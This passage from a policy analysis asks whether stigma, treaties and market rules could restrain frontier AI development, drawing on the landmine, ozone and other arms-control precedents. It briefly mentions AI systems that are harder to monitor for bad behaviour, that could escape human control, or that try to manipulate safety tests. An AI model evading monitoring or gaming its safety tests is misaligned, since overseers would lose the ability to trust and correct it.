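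Coxon's resignation drew a great deal of attention and probably affected the timing. It is less likely to have changed Amodei's mind, because he had already said at Davos in January that AI was moving too fast and that regulation should force the leaders to slow down. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February with a similar warning (Semafor, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'*, 2026), but no comparable response followed.

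The calls had little visible effect on what companies released. Within days, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also covered OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and concerns that it was harder to monitor for bad behaviour. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma in which all of them might prefer a slower race, but each loses by slowing down alone. A chief executive can call for a collective slowdown without giving anything up until it happens.

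Only a government could make all the American companies slow down together, and the US government was reluctant to do so. Donald Trump said "very negative forces" were exaggerating fears about AI. The White House Accord, which the companies signed later that month, put no limit on what they could build. The September calls may still matter for any future agreement, since companies that have publicly asked for a slower pace will find it more awkward to fight a law that imposes one.

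### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading after its initial public offering. Its signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and was racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accused it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers' mention of the pledges referred to the February change.

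The psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and leaders of groups that want to pause AI signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the boycott campaign. The company raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the shares were offered at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, up 17 percent. One day was very little time for the campaign to work, and nobody knows what the price would have been without it, but a record share sale is hard to reconcile with an effective boycott.

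Anthropic's IPO filing warns investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). For shareholders, then, caution is also a financial risk. Losing support in the safety movement may hurt the company more slowly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a split between Anthropic and the movement that helped create it, and some of the researchers the company wants to hire come from that movement.

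The campaign used what Petrova calls immanent critique, judging the company by principles it claims to hold. This works best on companies that have claimed the most principles. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but the statement named none of them. If a company learns that safety promises mainly expose it to charges of hypocrisy, it may make fewer.

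Insurers could be harder to win over, because they lose money when things go wrong. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. They were reacting to the possible size of the claims, not to stigma, and the exclusions more directly affect companies that use AI than those that build it. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, which could bring the pressure closer to developers. There is little sign yet that this pressure has changed how any developer trains a model.

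### Whether a signature predicts conduct

If pressure mostly produces statements, it matters whether companies do what they say. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. A company got a point if documents it published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

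| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The worst results were on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. Eleven companies scored zero. The average was about 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

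Some of these scores are probably too low, since companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret and had promised to publish only some of the information. Others are too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they didn't make models that generate either.

The study also can't show that signing changed anything, because it has no scores from before the commitments or from companies that never signed. Its results do fit what Downs and colleagues would expect. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The seven companies that signed first scored 69 percent on average and the next eight 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited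 the first group's business better.

Companies with good scores may still later refuse or drop commitments. Meta scored better than most and then refused to sign the European code. Anthropic came second and dropped its promise to pause 14 months after the period the study covers. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course by 2026. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state precisely what would count as keeping them, and that companies report publicly on what they did, perhaps after six months.

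### Acts clear enough to condemn

Stigma seems to require an act that outsiders can recognise and that a company could give up without closing down. A photograph can show whether a soldier has laid a mine, but it is much harder to show that a company is "racing." Anthropic could agree in September that the race was too fast, attribute its own speed to the race, and continue.

| Act | Is the line clear? | Could outsiders see it? |
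|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence | No. Nobody can say in advance which model will qualify. | Perhaps only afterwards |
| Using AI to build its successor | No. AI's share of the work rises gradually. | Only if the company discloses it |
| Training above a computing limit | Yes, though the limit must fall as methods improve. | Not without inspections |
| Supplying AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Partly. Both terms need agreed definitions. | Often not, because contracts are secret |
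| Releasing a leading model without an independent test | Yes, if the rule names the tester and the test. | Yes |
| Offering a tool that makes sexual images of children | Yes | Yes, once users share the images |

The last of these already carries a strong stigma, and the EU has banned it, but it has the least to do with the dangers of frontier AI. The signatories of the October and November statements worry most about the acts at the top of the table, which are the least clearly defined.

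A clear line can be arbitrary, as with the cluster munitions ban's limit of ten submunitions. A computing limit could work similarly if companies had to declare their largest training runs, although a figure like 10^25 calculations will never shock people the way a wounded child does.

A clear line is not enough either. The companies' old bans on military work were fairly specific, but the companies dropped them when governments became eager customers. Anthropic's two surviving refusals were narrower and lost it one customer, though a very powerful one, whereas a pause would have put its whole business at risk. Its conduct in February could therefore mean either that specific promises last longer or simply that promises last longer when keeping them puts less business at risk.

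Releasing an untested model looks like the best target for a campaign. The public would know the release date and whether an outside body had published test results, and a company could comply by waiting a few weeks. Customers could ask for the test before buying, and so could insurers. Such a campaign would be weak against models that a company uses only internally, as the EU's AI Act is. Campaigners would have to demand the test before a company uses a model for its own research, and they would depend on employees to tell them if the company skipped it.

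## Which conditions of the earlier treaties hold for frontier AI

A company that releases a model without an independent test does so in public. The campaign against landmines also benefited from violations being visible, but it had other advantages, the most important being that most armies could do without the weapon. The earlier cases differ in several such conditions, which may explain why some non-signatories changed their conduct and others did not.

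### The cases compared

| Case | Value to outsiders | Substitutes | Visible harm and violations? | Members' control of inputs or markets | Retaliation | Change in outsiders' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Low for most, high for states that fear invasion | Some | Both | Little | Little | Large fall in use and production, partly reversed since 2022 |
| Cluster munitions ban | Moderate, high when shells run short | Some | Both | Some, through investors and arms buyers | Lobbying | A few manufacturers stopped, but new production is growing |
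| Nuclear weapons ban | Very high | None | Both | Very little | Pressure on members to withdraw | None that anyone can identify |
| International Criminal Court | High, because trials threaten soldiers and leaders | Genuine investigations at home | Often, but evidence is hard to get | Arrests on members' territory | Sanctions on judges, then on the Court | Some leaders travel less |
| Ozone treaty | Moderate and falling | Good | Yes, through measurements and trade data | Most of the world market | None | Every country joined |
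| Kyoto Protocol | High | Few and costly | Yes, through emissions data | None used | None | No clear change |
| EU aviation charge | Low cost, but a dispute over sovereignty | A similar scheme at home | Yes | Access to European airports | Blocked Airbus orders | The EU retreated, and a weaker global scheme followed |

Non-signatories changed their behavior most when the activity was easy to give up. Manufacturers had replacements for CFCs, and most armies that stopped laying mines did not expect an invasion. Nuclear weapons are hard to give up, and the states that have them were still increasing spending on them in 2026, according to *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026).

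Visible harm was not enough by itself to make a nuclear weapons treaty work without the nuclear-armed states, even though everyone knows what the weapons do and which states have them. The EU had market power, but that was not enough to protect its aviation charge, which Chinese retaliation helped defeat. Members of the ozone treaty avoided such retaliation because the largest market was on their side.

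*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) supports the emphasis on value with a broader survey of attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty. It concludes that a weapon's military value matters most to whether states want a limit. The limit is then more likely to work if the line between what is allowed and what is banned is clear, states are able to comply and to check compliance, and few countries need to agree. An agreement's legal status seemed to make almost no difference.

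They also stress reciprocity, which is missing from the table. Gas is useful in war, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, but most armies have avoided it, partly because they feared being gassed in return. Middle powers cannot make that kind of threat over AI. If an American company trains a dangerous model, the Netherlands cannot train one in response and can only withhold something else.

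Seven cases are too few to show which of the six conditions affected the outcomes, especially as the conditions tend to occur together. For example, governments rarely retaliate over something they hardly value. The cases are also not a random sample, because campaigners choose causes they think they can win, and treaties that were never signed are easy to forget. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because restraint without a treaty is hard to count. Scharre and Lamberth cite neutron bombs, which the United States and the Soviet Union did not race to build even though they had no formal agreement.

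Scharre and Lamberth rated the landmine ban "generally successful, with some exceptions" in 2022, so their assessment doesn't account for the five members that left later.

### A ban on one use

A ban on a single use of AI, such as weapons that choose human targets without a person's approval, is the closest match to the landmine treaty. It would not restrict most military and civilian AI, and non-members would have little reason to punish members for adopting it.

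The match with the earlier treaties is weaker on value and substitutes. An army can keep a human operator in control of a drone only while the radio link works. Members of an agreement would also control few of the inputs, because the parts and software have many civilian uses.

Harm from military AI is becoming visible, but responsibility for it is much harder to establish than for a mine injury. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation that blamed old data in the Pentagon's AI targeting system, which still listed the school as a military site. The weapon did not act alone, since people had deferred to the system, so a ban on autonomous weapons might not have covered the strike.

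Scharre and Lamberth found that, in past weapons agreements, complete bans lasted better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. The early limits on submarines and bombing, for example, allowed some uses and collapsed in wartime. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties state a simple ban and put the complicated exceptions in the definitions. For new technology, Scharre and Lamberth recommend defining a weapon by its intended effect, as the ban on blinding lasers does, because technical details soon go out of date. Their finding about complete bans suggests that the prohibitions in the "two-tier" proposal for autonomous weapons would last better than its regulations.

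Some limits might hold without outside pressure. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argues that human control over lethal force is self-enforcing, because an army whose machines escalate without permission endangers itself first. He argues that crisis hotlines between rivals are self-enforcing too. The argument is convincing for hotlines but less so for drones that keep losing their radio link.

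### Safety duties for models on sale

Rules for models that are for sale look more like the ozone treaty's trade rules. A developer gives up little, because it can keep selling the model after testing and documenting it. The release is public, and a regulator can ask for the documentation.

Members also control access to their markets, which developers want. IGCC, a University of California research institute, points out that South Korea's AI rules in practice apply to every frontier developer because all of them have Korean users.

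Retaliation is the main danger. The United States has already threatened tariffs over European digital rules, and it could restrict members' access to American models. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* treats Washington's forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models and its technology sanctions on the International Criminal Court as warnings to allies that a foreign government can cut off systems they depend on. But American companies would lose sales if Washington cut off allies, so they would have a reason to lobby against it.

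These duties have already lasted longer than the aviation charge did, perhaps because complying with them costs companies less than fighting them would. But they cannot apply to a model that a developer never sells.

### A halt to frontier training

A halt would require the United States and China to give up the pursuit of a lead in AI, which both governments value very highly. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes Donald Trump on the AI race: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Nothing could substitute for that lead, although existing models could provide many of the commercial benefits of new ones.

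Violations would also be hard to detect. Large data centres are easy to spot, but it is hard to tell from outside what their chips are doing. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of international security agreements, concludes that an AI agreement may need on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. The landmine and cluster munitions bans have no formal inspections. A country that refused to join a halt would also be very unlikely to admit inspectors.

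The halt's one advantage is that its members control inputs to frontier AI. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls countries that control key points in technology supply chains "technological swing states" and argues that they can influence the balance between the great powers. This makes a halt less hopeless than the nuclear ban, whose members had nothing the nuclear-armed states needed for their weapons. But using this control would invite retaliation at least as severe as the Court faced.

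Researchers disagree about whether fear of catastrophe would make the leaders more willing to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes most of the prize but everyone suffers if there is a catastrophe. A government that expects its rival to go ahead faces the danger either way, so the danger gives it little reason to wait. In this model, a higher shared risk widens the range of conditions in which governments race even though they would be better off not racing.

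*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is dangerous even for the winner. In its final payoff table, two governments that hold back get 5 points each, while one that races alone gets 3 and leaves its rival with 0. A government that trusts its rival to hold back therefore does best by holding back too. This result depends on the paper's choice to raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. At 3, a government whose rival held back would get the same payoff whether it raced or not.

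Detection matters in both papers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines chips that could help check compliance. In one example, a government would cheat only if it thought its odds of winning were at least three to one, and faster detection lowers those odds. Countries that make chips or chip-making machines could in principle require such checks in what they export, which might be easier to sustain than an embargo.

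A company may therefore pay for a safety test to get access to a market, and disapproval can lead a government to give up a weapon its army rarely uses. Neither market access nor disapproval seems likely to restrain a government that believes it is about to win a decisive race.

### Who has to be covered

A landmine treaty does some good as soon as a country that was laying mines joins it. Suppose ten countries lay mines and the eight that lay the fewest agree to stop. People in those eight countries are safer even if the other two carry on.

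The danger of a global AI catastrophe is different because a few projects create most of it and everyone is exposed to it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls this kind of risk "non-excludable" because it affects all countries regardless of who builds the system. A country that bans frontier training at home protects its people from its own projects but not from other countries' projects.

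An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Say that each of two leading projects has a 5 percent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, each of eight followers has a 0.1 percent chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

**1 − 0.95² × 0.999⁸ ≈ 10.5%**

| Who stops | Annual risk that remains |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.5% |
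| All eight followers | 9.75% |
| One leader | 5.8% |
| Both leaders | 0.8% |

An agreement that stopped every follower would remove only about 7 percent of the risk. The chance of catastrophe over ten years would fall from 67 percent to 64 percent. The eight could achieve the same reduction by getting each leader to cut its annual risk from 5 percent to 4.6 percent. The effect of an AI agreement on risk therefore depends far more on what its members get the leaders to do than on what the members give up themselves.

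Duties for models on sale are modest, but they do better by this measure than their content suggests because they apply to the leading developers' models. A test that found one serious flaw in time could be worth more than a complete ban on training in countries that were not going to train anything dangerous.

The example leaves out two complications. If both leaders use similar methods, they may fail for the same reason, and stopping only one would help less than the table implies. Followers would also become more dangerous as they caught up with the halted leaders. If each of the eight reached an annual risk of 1 percent, their combined annual risk would be 7.7 percent. Finke puts China about seven months behind the United States and gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre. A halt would therefore have to start with the leaders and soon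 include the followers.

### How long it took

| Case | Start | Treaty or law | Change among outsiders | Years from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 1992, campaign founded | 1997 | Only two governments still laid mines regularly from 2007 | 15 |
| Cluster munitions | 2003, coalition founded | 2008 | Manufacturers in Singapore and the United States stopped in 2015–16 | 12–13 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2010, Red Cross appeal | 2017 | None by 2026 | 16 so far |
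| CFCs | 1974, first scientific warning | 1987 | India joined in 1992 | 18 |
| Aviation emissions | 2008, EU law | 2008 | Global scheme in 2016 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2012, campaign founded | None | None by 2026 | 14 so far |

The other two cases, the International Criminal Court and the Kyoto Protocol, are no more encouraging. Both date from the late 1990s, and neither has clearly changed American conduct.

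If the call to prohibit superintelligence, which began in October 2025, moved as fast as the landmine campaign, it would produce a treaty in 2030 and broadly change the conduct of those outside the treaty in about 2040. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues cited forecasts that AI would automate AI research between 2028 and 2033, and some forecasters have since moved their estimates to 2027. Unless those forecasts are badly wrong, stigma alone will work too slowly to bring about a halt.

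This problem affects safety duties less because the EU's are already enforceable. A home government can also act much faster than a treaty conference, as the US government did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Amir notes that the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. He adds that, according to Anthropic, rival systems could already reproduce the weakness that had prompted the order, so even suddenly halting one company's models may not remove a danger.

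Countries can save time by negotiating before the danger is close. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in AI doing AI research by itself or more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests. If these appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, the two countries would slow or stop certain kinds of development. She does not think perfect verification is possible and would settle for making cheating detectable and disadvantageous. Middle powers could draft such a list and apply it to models on their own markets, but the United States and China would still control whether development slowed or stopped.

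### The landmine analogy

Campaigners for limits on AI have often used landmines as their model. In 2018 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a pledge by researchers and companies not to help build lethal autonomous weapons, arguing that shame could influence countries that never sign a treaty. "This approach actually worked for land mines," he said, because American companies had stopped making them (Common Dreams, 2018). The companies did stop, but the United States had ended exports five years before the landmine treaty, so the business was already shrinking. Demand for AI, by contrast, is growing very quickly.

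Supporters of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons made a similar argument in Fortune (2021). They pointed to the moral pressure that the landmine ban put on non-parties and to Barack Obama's 2014 limits on American mines, which did not last.

Wan and colleagues make a better case from a study of 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and nearly 40 percent of the 128 have no oversight. They conclude that the political conditions for verification no longer exist. They still recommend that willing states copy the cluster munitions process for military AI, because it created a new standard and made violations damaging to a government's reputation. This recommendation is consistent with their conclusion for a weapon ban, which can do some good without inspections. It is of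 little help for a halt to training, which would need the kind of verification they say governments have stopped creating.

The most direct objection is that stigma worked because of the unusual politics of the 1990s. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that in the "afterglow of the Cold War's demise," many governments felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway. In *25 Years of the Ottawa Treaty*, von Dessien (2022) calls the treaty an unlikely blueprint for later negotiations. She adds that landmine campaigners could contrast a complete ban with weak existing rules, while campaigners against autonomous weapons have no such rules to point to.

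The cluster munitions and nuclear bans show that majorities could still make treaties after the 1990s, but changing the conduct of countries outside a treaty has become harder. The cluster munitions ban still has some influence on them, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Follow-up initiatives and challenges*, because the United States took more than a year to approve sending the weapon to Ukraine and had to justify the decision as an exception. A year's delay would be valuable in AI, but only if a rival seven months behind also delayed.

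Kamnerdrat (*From Landmines to Algorithms*, 2026) thinks the partnership between middle powers and campaigners could still work for AI weapons, but identifies three things the current campaign lacks. People could see the harm mines did, whereas opponents can dismiss the dangers of autonomous weapons as futuristic. Public pressure led France and Britain to break with the United States over mines, but no permanent member of the Security Council has yet given up on the forum that negotiates on AI weapons by consensus. The campaigners are also divided, because their leaders wanted to talk only about protecting civilians and pressed the scientists among them to drop arguments about arms races. Some experts thought dropping those arguments weakened the case. The arms race is most of the case for an agreement on frontier AI, so campaigners could not leave it out.

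There is some interest in repeating Canada's role. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa where policy experts discussed a coalition that Canada might lead. Supporters of stricter limits tend to use other precedents. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that countries can cooperate to prevent catastrophe. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which the United States, China, Russia and others jointly deter a country that refuses to stop. Both examples include the most powerful states, so they support the case for a treaty with those states better than the case for one without them.

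The Consortium's account of stigma is more useful for an agreement that starts without the leading developers. The Consortium argues that disapproval restrained the United States more than other military powers, at a time when the United States had no equal and could accept some restraint at little risk. Most leading AI developers are American, so pressure that works mainly on the United States would address more of the problem than it did with mines. But the United States now has a close rival in AI. The Consortium recommends that campaigners find partners inside non-democratic countries, which for frontier AI would mean China.
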